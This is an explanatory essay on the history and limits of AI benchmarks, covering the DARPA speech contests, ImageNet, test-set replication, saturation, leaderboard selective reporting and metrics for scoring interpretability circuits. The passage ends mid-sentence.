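# How AI Research Measures Progress, and What Measures Other Than Benchmarks Would Reward

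## How AI research came to measure progress by test scores

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the part of computer science concerned with building machines that can do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as following speech, translating a text or playing chess. Most of it today is machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit example data, whereas many older AI programs followed rules that people wrote. Researchers usually use test scores to decide whether new work counts as an advance. A group proposes a method, runs it on a dataset that other groups have also used, and claims an advance if the method beats the best earlier score.

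Besides test scores, researchers could judge a method by its running cost, its safety, whether others can repeat the result, or whether anyone now understands why it works. The field had no common test for roughly its first thirty years. Researchers began scoring methods this way in the late 1980s, when the American military's research agency wanted to fund speech recognition without paying for claims that researchers couldn't back up.

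### The parts of a benchmark

Speech recognition makes a simple example. The task is to turn a recording of someone talking into written words. The dataset is a collection of recordings with correct transcripts. Researchers build their systems on one part of it (the training set), and the organisers hold back another part (the test set), so that nobody can do well by memorising the answers. The metric is usually the word error rate. A scorer lines up the system's transcript with the correct one and counts the words the system got wrong (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I), then divides by the number of words N in the correct transcript:

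WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the speaker said "the boat leaves at nine tonight" and the system wrote "the boat leaves at five", the system made one substitution and one deletion in six words, an error rate of 33%. Omitting "the" and writing "five" instead of "nine" count equally in this metric.

A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset and a metric. The state of the art is the best score reported on it so far, and a leaderboard is the public ranking of scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, also count the leaderboard as a component. Their example is MNIST, whose dataset is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the task is to identify the digit in each one. Current methods classify about 99.87% of the images correctly, so MNIST is saturated, meaning that leading systems score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

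A capability gain is an increase in what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone understands why. If a laboratory cuts a speech recognizer's word error rate from 33% to 10% by training the same model on far more recordings, that is a capability gain, even if the paper reporting it contains no new idea about speech.

### Organic and formal evaluation

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) is a history, covering 1956 to 2021, of how AI research came to measure progress by test scores. Koch and Peterson drew on archives, including the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford, and on 45 in-depth interviews with academics, company researchers and the government programme managers who introduced the first contests. To check the interviewees' accounts, they counted how many of 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 used each method.

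They distinguish two ways of judging research. Organic evaluation is slow. Three to five reviewers accept a paper, and then the rest of the field decides over the following years whether to use the idea, cite it or ignore it. People weigh novelty against robustness, cost, significance and much else, with no fixed weights. Formal evaluation judges research by one or a few numbers fixed in advance. It needs a central body to choose the number, and enough standardisation to make different groups' results comparable. Most sciences use both. Research on how a class of bacteria behaves is evaluated organically, but once it becomes the basis of a treatment, people want a clear answer by a known date.

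A funder would understandably prefer formal evaluation, because organic evaluation takes an unpredictable amount of time, and in the meantime outsiders can't tell whether a field is advancing or just busy. In a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Koch guessed that for some tasks perhaps five graduate students can read a paper, look at the code and judge the contribution in detail. A score gives everyone else, including funders, a way to assess the contribution. But whoever chooses the measure also largely chooses what the field will work on, which is why Koch and Peterson treat arguments about evaluation as arguments about a field's autonomy.

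### Thirty years without a shared test

Historians usually date AI as an academic field from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Within a few years its leading figures were pursuing different approaches. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon, wanted programs that solved problems as people do, with rules of thumb. John McCarthy held that the highest form of intelligence was reasoning by formal logic. Marvin Minsky thought intelligence would emerge from many limited modules acting together. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built artificial neural networks, which connect simple units loosely modelled on brain cells.

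These camps disagreed about whether a good theory should be true to the brain, true to the mind or mathematically clean, and they had no test that could have settled the question. Each demonstrated its ideas on toy problems such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or a robot moving virtual blocks. Success on these problems seldom carried over to larger ones, because the number of possibilities a rule-based program has to consider grows much faster than the problem itself. Researchers still made large promises. Simon speculated in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1966, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer.

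The money came mostly from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, originally ARPA), which funded people more than projects. Koch and Peterson describe annual grants of two to three million dollars to a few elite groups, with few conditions. According to a DARPA-commissioned history they quote, the agency's managers in the 1980s lacked the technical knowledge to assess the work, so they watched the speakers for nervousness and the other grant-holders for signs of boredom.

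In the late 1970s and 1980s, investors put large sums into expert systems, programs that reasoned from if-then rules hand-coded by specialists. These systems succeeded at narrow jobs such as reading mass spectrometry reports but failed at broad ones like medical diagnosis. One system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because no rule linked the disease to the patient's sex. Start-ups closed, grants became scarce, and "AI" became "a dirty word", as one speech researcher of the time put it.

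It is hard to say how much of this a shared test would have prevented. Koch and Peterson blame the lack of evaluation, but also weak computers and a poor scientific understanding of the mind, which a test would not have fixed. A test might have led to the disappointment a decade earlier, which would have saved money but not produced a better method.

### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

Speech recognition had a poor reputation even before the collapse. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and added that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor". Funding remained scarce for most of the next fifteen years.

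In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed that researchers compete to get the highest accuracy on recordings their systems had never processed. The winner would receive the grant, and every entrant would have to share its methods. The scheme was originally meant as insurance against fraud, according to the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011).

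The scheme became the common task framework, which organises research around shared data, a hidden test set and automatic scoring. The linguist Mark Liberman, whom Koch and Peterson interviewed, similarly defines a common task in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016) as a formal metric and a body of shared training data, on which researchers compete openly to compare approaches. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many of the principles DARPA used to Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters. Highleyman shared his dataset with other researchers by post.

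According to Koch and Peterson, Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. The two entrants were Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon, with a rule-based system, and the company BBN Technologies, with a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unobserved steps, roughly the sounds the speaker intended, each producing the audible signal with some probability. A program estimates those probabilities from transcribed recordings, then looks for the words most likely to have produced a new recording.

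The statistical system won, to everyone's surprise, but with only two systems and a small margin, the result could easily have been luck. The next year Wayne invited five more teams, and the hidden Markov model won again, this time decisively.

Linguists had known of such models since the 1960s but dismissed them as "dumb engineering", one of BBN's scientists recalled. Everyone also knew that counting correct words was a crude measure that ignored meaning, idiom and how much each word mattered in a sentence. Yet it settled a question that years of argument had left open, in favour of the statistical approach, which had less theoretical prestige. Statistical models could also improve with more data and faster computers, whereas rule-based models needed people to write more rules.

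One of Liberman's colleagues complained that formal evaluation was "like being in first grade again". DARPA now picked the problems, divided them into tasks, and invited companies to compete alongside universities. Researchers accepted this partly because there was little other funding.

The people who ran the programme rate it highly. Liberman and Wayne later wrote a joint history, and the preview from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) credits DARPA's quantitative targets and the common task method, along with strong multiyear funding, growing datasets and faster computers. Because all of these arrived together, we can't tell from the language technologies of the following decades how much the scoring contributed by itself. In *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), Liberman also argues that shared tasks, with frequent meetings to discuss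 results, created large research communities across organisations and countries, a benefit that has little to do with ranking.

### From speech to ImageNet

Benchmarks spread from speech to language processing, then to information retrieval and computer vision. As a graduate student, David Aha put several datasets in an online repository at the University of California, Irvine, where anyone could download them. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), treats benchmarking on datasets as the core of applied machine learning for the decades that followed. Conferences began to host contests without DARPA. Koch and Peterson write that, over time, the major venues came to require a state-of-the-art result instead of theoretical novelty, though such a result did not guarantee a paper's acceptance.

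For some twenty-five years, measuring progress by test scores did not narrow the field to one method. Accuracy mattered most, but researchers also used other standards. The first editor of the field's first journal asked authors for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as empirical results. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so reward methods that learn from little data. Theorists studied how accuracy trades off against computing time or the simplicity of a model. Several families of methods were popular in turn: decision trees, whose reasoning a person can follow; support vector machines, which combined good scores with statistical guarantees; and Bayesian models, which build on explicit probabilities. They all scored reasonably well on the data and computers of the time, so researchers could choose among them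 for other reasons.

That changed after the ImageNet contest of 2012. ImageNet then held 1.3 million labelled photographs, far more than any earlier academic dataset, and entrants had to name the objects in them. AlexNet, a neural network, won with an error rate over 10% below any competitor's, according to Koch and Peterson. Its design was close to that of LeNet, which Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The advance was training on graphics cards, which made a far larger network practical. AlexNet had eight hidden layers and 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with LeNet's three layers and 10,000 parameters.

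Neural networks had been out of favour for years. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around them, and thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the community might have taken many more years to accept them, or might never have done so. This is one person's view of what might have happened, but it is consistent with the speech contests. In both cases a shared test led experts to take seriously a method they had looked down on, which counts against the view that benchmarks make a field conservative.

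### One method multiplies

Koch and Peterson searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords belonging to five approaches and estimated how quickly new papers on each appeared. From 2013, papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) multiplied. Papers on the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a separate study of the same shift, also takes 2013 as its first year.

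Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, a field in which one approach and one measure of success crowd out the others. They explain it partly by career incentives. If a high-status publication requires a state-of-the-art score, the safest plan is to take whatever method currently holds the record and improve it slightly. After 2012 that method was a neural network. But the same incentive existed in the 1990s, when half a dozen families of methods flourished, so it can't be the full explanation, and they don't claim it is. The other families could not exploit graphics cards and huge datasets to the same extent. With neural networks, a bigger model and more data reliably produced a better score, which also moved influence towards the companies that owned the data and the machines.

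The last part of the explanation is that deep learning has little theory. Large networks are hard to interpret and their training comes with few mathematical guarantees, so reviewers lost some of their other grounds for judging a method. In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy while accepting an award for earlier work at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. LeCun replied angrily that preferring methods because they have a theory, when others work better, is like looking for lost keys under the street light. He didn't dispute that the theory was missing but argued that it didn't matter much, and he is right if accuracy is the only thing that counts as progress.

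The counts are good evidence about timing but weaker evidence about cause. The 14 venues leave out the International Conference on Learning Representations, which deep learning researchers founded in 2013, so the true growth was probably steeper. They also leave out statistics journals, where some of the Bayesian work may have gone. More seriously, no similar field did without benchmarks, so there is nothing to compare against directly. Deep learning might have become dominant under organic evaluation too, only later, because it was better at things people wanted done. *From inference to prediction* (2026) offers a partial comparison. It finds that since 2015 deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in all four domains it covers, while linear and logistic regression have stagnated or fallen behind. Many of those fields still rely mainly on peer review. This may mean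 that deep learning didn't need leaderboards to displace its rivals, but it is also consistent with Koch and Peterson's argument that a science which adopts deep learning tends to import the habits that came with it.

A retitled version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, covers the same years but claims that causation ran in both directions. In the 2024 title, benchmarking "set the stage" for deep learning. The later abstract describes a symbiosis in which benchmarking rewarded the accuracy at which deep learning excelled, while the opacity of deep learning made organic evaluation harder and so left benchmarking with less competition. The earlier abstract presents AI as a challenge to the belief that science needs free exploration, while the later one ends with a warning that law, art and other fields could narrow in the same way. Neither version appears to have passed peer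 review or been published in a journal. The later one still circulates as a preprint, and Koch's University of Chicago profile page, *Bernard Koch*, describes his work on evaluation systems as current research.

### The values that papers appeal to

If accuracy is the value that counts, researchers should appeal to it when they justify their work. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examines this using 100 highly cited papers. According to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the team selected the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They then went through more than 3,500 sentences and marked the values each paper presented as desirable. Two people coded 40% of the papers independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected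 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for this kind of judgement, but it leaves room for dispute about individual cases.

The papers appealed to performance more than to any other value. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites the first version of the study, from 2021, which put the share at 87% of papers. Birhane and colleagues also found that the highly cited papers had increasingly close ties to both technology companies and elite universities. The sample consists of the field's successes, so it is a good source for learning what the community rewards but not what the average researcher cares about.

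*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) gives a more mixed picture from a much larger sample. It applied word-list classifiers for ten values to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision papers stressed performance, as expected, but also generalisability and novelty. Across the AI subfields, mentions of seven of the ten values rose during the decade, when Koch and Peterson see the field converging on a single value. Both findings can be true, because an author can easily put "simple framework" in an abstract, and a paper can name five virtues but be accepted because of its results table. Neither Jiang's team nor Birhane's measured what persuaded the reviewers.

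## What a benchmark score shows and what it leaves out

A researcher who reports a new record and concludes that the field has progressed relies on four premises:

1. The ranking holds on new data, so the winning system would also win on examples nobody has used yet.
2. The test measures the ability in its name.
3. The gain comes from a better idea, and not from more computing power, more tuning or selective reporting.
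4. Gains of this kind are what the field should want.

Some of these premises can be true when others are false. For example, a speech recognizer that improves only because its makers trained it on more recordings can satisfy the first two premises but not the third.

### Whether the ranking holds on new data

Freiesleben and Zezulka give the statistical reason for trusting a test score. A model's average error on the test set is a good estimate of its error on all data of the same kind if there are enough test examples, they are independent samples of that data, and nobody used them to build the model. Machine learning researchers have ignored the last condition for decades. They put popular test sets online, where anyone can score a model, adjust it and score it again. After enough rounds, a model may fit the quirks of those examples, a problem known as overfitting. In an essay for the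 Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that benchmarks worked even though they shouldn't have.

The best evidence that they did work comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They drew images from the original sources, which for ImageNet meant photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period. They also followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet they hired workers on the same online marketplace, and for CIFAR-10 two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the first version. They then ran a decade's worth of models on the old test sets and the new ones, which had 10,000 images for ImageNet and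 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. On the more lenient count, which allows a model five guesses per image, it dropped from 96% to 90%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely changed. AlexNet, the winner of 2012, came 64th on both sets. A straight line predicts the new ImageNet score from the old one quite accurately:

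new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

For a model that scored 78.0% on the old images, the line gives 66.4%, and the real figure for one such model was 66.1%.

The slope of the line helps explain the drop. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and later models lost slightly less than earlier ones. These later models came out of more rounds of tuning, so they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting the quirks of the old test set. Recht and colleagues therefore think their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test set.

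An accuracy of 83% means little by itself, since a small change in how people pick the images can move it by ten points. The ranking of models carries over much better. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study in which 16 models trained on ImageNet kept nearly the same order on other image tasks. Hardt describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. He concludes that rankings are the main thing science gets from benchmarks.

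This is strong evidence for image classification. But the ImageNet models in the replication scored from 21% to 83% on the old images, and a ranking is easy to preserve over such a wide range. The ranking was less stable near the top, where the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first.

### How a shared ranking speeds up research

Machine learning researchers customarily justify new algorithms by their record scores. Hardt calls this custom the "iron rule" of machine learning, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. It lets people who disagree about theory agree about results, as the speech contests of the 1980s did.

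In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of recent AI research to "frictionless reproducibility", which combines shared data, shared code that others can rerun exactly, and open challenges with a public leaderboard. A researcher can repeat another group's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and post the result. Donoho also describes what happens when one of the three is missing. Without a challenge, researchers have no defined task and no score to beat. Without shared code, as in the million-dollar Netflix contest that ended in 2009, competitors can't build on each other's methods. Clinical researchers often can't share patient records, so they have no common dataset for comparing their predictions.

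Donoho's evidence is mostly the history of fields that adopted all three practices. Those fields also received a lot of money, so the effect of the practices alone is uncertain. He also accepts that a winning entry may be "a set of random tweaks with no rhyme or reason" that came first by chance. He relies on other researchers to discover this by inspecting the method, which they can do only if the winner publishes it.

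### Models trained on different, undisclosed data

Entrants in the ImageNet contest trained on the same photographs, so a better score probably meant a better method. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous collections of web text, don't share a training set. Outsiders usually don't know what text a given model was trained on, and that text may include the test questions or something close to them.

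Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed and a stronger one has not. His remedy is to train every model briefly on the same task-specific examples before the test. That makes the comparison fairer, but outsiders can do it only with models whose owners allow further training. It also measures how good a model could become at the task, while a customer may want to know how good it is as sold.

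Language models also do many tasks, so their developers often average scores from many tests and rank models by the result. Hardt likens this to an election, where no method of combining votes is perfect. Adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models, even though those models haven't changed. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes. The stability that researchers found with ImageNet therefore doesn't extend to these averages.

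Marking the answers is another difficulty. As models become more capable than the people who evaluate them, researchers have begun to use language models as judges, though these tend to favour their own output. Statistical methods can use some human labels to correct for this bias. But when the model being evaluated is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

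### Saturation

A ranking also requires gaps between the top models that are too large to be due to chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this requirement is not met in 60 text benchmarks that major developers report or other researchers often cite. It calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest anyone has observed. It uses the term stagnation when the top models' scores cluster well below what is possible, because a new kind of model may spread them out again.

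Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the uncertainty one would expect from a test of n questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, SE. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%. Then SE is 4.4 percentage points and S is about 0.82, which puts the benchmark in the "high" band.

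By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (S of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were above 0.9. The share rises from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five years, though the trend is not statistically significant. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

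The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. With the usual version, the uncertainty in the example above falls to 0.44 points and S falls to nearly zero. When they tried this on their own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated ones. They also report that larger tests are less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, because more questions make SE smaller.

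Saturation can be good news, as Akhtar and colleagues stress, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. A recent example is FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier opened with 50 problems in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch had published a corrected set of 43 in the meantime (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI, 2026), as part of a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections are very unlikely to explain most of such a large rise, so models did get much better at these problems. But within 14 months, the tier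 had become useless for ranking the best models.

### Whether the test measures the ability in its name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where an intelligence test may predict school marks well even if it's unclear whether it measures intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to benchmarks and treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, so the same test can support one claim but not another. They ask researchers to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it depends on, look for evidence on each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

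Moving from an ImageNet score to a claim about image classification requires the score to hold first for similar photographs, then for other image datasets, and finally for image classification as people ordinarily understand it. More data can't settle the last step, because it depends on whether the benchmark is a reasonable version of the task, and ImageNet has some odd features. It gives each photograph one label, although about 20% of them have several plausible ones. Its organisers added 90 dog breeds to make the contest harder. The contest also counted an answer as correct if the official label was among the model's five guesses. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer on a street, a model that guessed miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would therefore be marked correct, while one that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign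 would be marked wrong.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often a model will be wrong outside the benchmark. Ranking models is enough to track engineering progress, but saying that a machine has reached human level requires the absolute score to be meaningful.

Low scores need equally careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used surveys of more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades and whether their households had suffered material hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 entries scored 0.23 for material hardship and lower for grades. The dataset may have been too small, or the surveys may have missed what mattered, so these scores don't establish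 that people's lives are unpredictable.

Validity is much harder to establish when the ability is as broad as "reasoning" or "general knowledge", because it is unclear what a representative sample of questions would contain. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines five of the most popular benchmarks of this kind. All five distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. Among the five, GPQA Diamond is 90% chemistry and physics, and Humanity's Last Exam is 41% mathematics. GPQA Diamond's creators wrote it to study how people could supervise an AI system on questions whose answers they can't easily check, but companies often present it as a measure of general ability.

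Developers also disagree about what a test measures. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it that way. Others presented it as a reasoning test, and xAI once used it as evidence of "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Errors don't seem to make a benchmark less popular. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had official answers that conflict with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in company announcements that year came after this estimate.

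SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem in programming. Models taking it must fix real faults in open-source software, and automatic tests check their repairs. Akhtar and colleagues use it as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than the models. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI looked at 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark. It found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A perfect programmer whose repairs differed from the ones those tests accept could therefore score as low as 84%.

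OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores by an unknown amount. With one error lowering scores and this one raising them, a difference of a few points between two models is very weak evidence of which one programs better.

### Where the gain came from

Even on a valid test, a higher score doesn't show why a system did better. A new system usually differs from the old one in several ways at once, such as its design, size, training data and the weeks people spent adjusting it. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Benchmark Lottery* that once a family of models becomes fashionable, more people tune it, and its scores improve partly for that reason. Nobody knows how much the same effort would have improved a rival, though Donoho suspects that it would often have helped as much. He cites later work showing that a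 more explainable and far cheaper design could have matched AlexNet's gain in 2012, and thinks that such a design might have attracted the same investment if someone had entered it. Nobody can test that, but the example shows that a win establishes little about ideas that weren't entered.

Dehghani and colleagues then tested how much winning depends on the choice of tasks in SuperGLUE, which averages a model's results on eight language tasks. They re-ranked about 55 models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks. Six different models came first across those combinations, and almost 60 of the 70 gave different orders for the top three places.

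This result is compatible with the ImageNet replication because the two studies changed different things. Recht and colleagues kept the task and replaced the pictures, while Dehghani and colleagues changed the tasks. Many of the SuperGLUE models were also variants of a single design, so they were probably close in quality. It seems that the smaller the gaps between models, the more easily their rankings change. That is awkward for a field in which, as Koch and Peterson describe, the safest way to publish is to improve slightly on the current record.

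Selective reporting is easier to demonstrate, because Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, were able to reproduce it. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and estimates these from all the results together. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that A wins is:

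P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Chatbot Arena's ranking method assumes that the results for each model are a fair sample. Singh and colleagues analysed two million of the site's contests between models, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, and found that this assumption often failed. The Arena let some companies test several versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025, and university laboratories had none.

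Publishing the best of several scores raises the expected result even if the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. The researchers checked this by submitting the same model twice without telling the Arena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions that did differ scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In the researchers' simulations, testing more versions also raised the best score, but the size of the effect is unclear because they report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

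If a company's 27 versions of a model differ in quality, part of the top-scoring version's lead is real, and choosing that version is ordinary product development. But the public sees only one score and can't tell how much of the lead is luck.

The same companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with openly available parameters got 29.7% between them. To test whether this matters, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little for other tasks, which suggests that the models had mostly learned what Arena visitors like. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena and so has an interest in the outcome.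 They disclose this in the paper, and the experiment with two identical copies doesn't depend on whether they judge rivals fairly.

A company can also choose which tests to mention. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in the public announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared with only one model. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created.

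Some of this variety is reasonable, since the sample includes models for images, sound and video, which need different tests. The study also covers only announcements, and a company may report more in its technical documents. But readers who rely on announcements usually can't compare a new model with its competitors on the same tests, and they don't know which results the company left out.

Organisers could fix much of this. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. Akhtar and colleagues want organisers to show the uncertainty of each score on leaderboards and to add new questions to benchmarks regularly. Regular renewal is not always reliable, however. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group proved that progress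 can stall after a few rounds when people keep adding examples that defeat the current models.

Better leaderboards would not settle whether the field should want gains of this kind. Even if a benchmark had a sound test and full disclosure, and its winner led because of a new idea, it would still rank a model that nobody understands above a slightly less accurate one whose workings researchers can explain. That ranking is right only if accuracy matters more than understanding.

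## How understanding of a model can be measured

Weighing understanding against accuracy requires a way to judge which explanation of a model is better. Interpretability researchers, who explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, have proposed several scores for this. The scores measure different things, partly because "understanding a model" can mean predicting what it will do, explaining how it does it, or being able to change it as intended.

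### Predicting, explaining and changing

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, usually favours "Mary" as the next word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 100,000 similar sentences and found that it rated the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. Someone who knows only that figure can predict which name the model will prefer in the next such sentence, but doesn't know how the model makes the choice or how to reverse it.

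An engineer could probably make the model prefer "John" by training it further on a few thousand sentences that end with "John". But the engineer still wouldn't know how the new model picks a name or what it would do with three names.

Researchers can also explain how a model works and still fail to predict or control it. Wang and colleagues found components that copy the right name to the output. When researchers switch these off, other components that don't normally do this job take over the copying. Someone who knew exactly how the first components work, but not about the backups, would wrongly expect the model to lose the ability and would have trouble removing it. A complete explanation would include the backups and be much more useful for prediction and control, but so far researchers claim complete explanations only for tiny models.

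### Scoring a circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads find the right name, so they looked for a circuit, a set of components and connections responsible for one behaviour.

A person could do the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one that remains. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe does much the same. Some attention heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word. Others use this signal to make a final group of heads attend less to "John", and that group then copies "Mary" as the answer.

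To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the activity along one route at a time with activity from a sentence containing three unrelated names. A sharp drop in the preference for "Mary" showed that the route mattered. They then checked what each head did. When a copying head was given a name in simulation, that name was among its five strongest outputs in over 95% of trials, compared with under 20% for an average head. The finished circuit uses 26 heads, each only at certain positions in the sentence, which amounts to 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

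Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit can do the task as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: the circuit contains all the components that the model uses for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no components that are irrelevant to the task.

Testing a circuit by itself means switching off everything else. The researchers did this by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar. Setting the outputs to zero would be too crude, because later parts of the model may rely on the heads' usual level of activity.

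The backup heads are a good reason to want more than faithfulness. A circuit without them could still be faithful, because they contribute little when everything else is working. The omission shows up only if someone switches off the regular copying heads in both the circuit and the whole model, because only the model then has backups that can take over.

The circuit did significantly better on these criteria than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the most demanding tests. The figure of 1.1% also understates how much of the model the circuit needs. GPT-2 small also has layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately, and Wang and colleagues left all of them running. When they switched off every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit depends on a lot of computation that the explanation doesn't describe.

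Later researchers turned faithfulness into a continuous score so that they could compare circuits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give a widely used version. The researcher takes a reference input on which the model doesn't show the behaviour, inserts the circuit's activity from an input on which it does, and measures how much of the behaviour appears:

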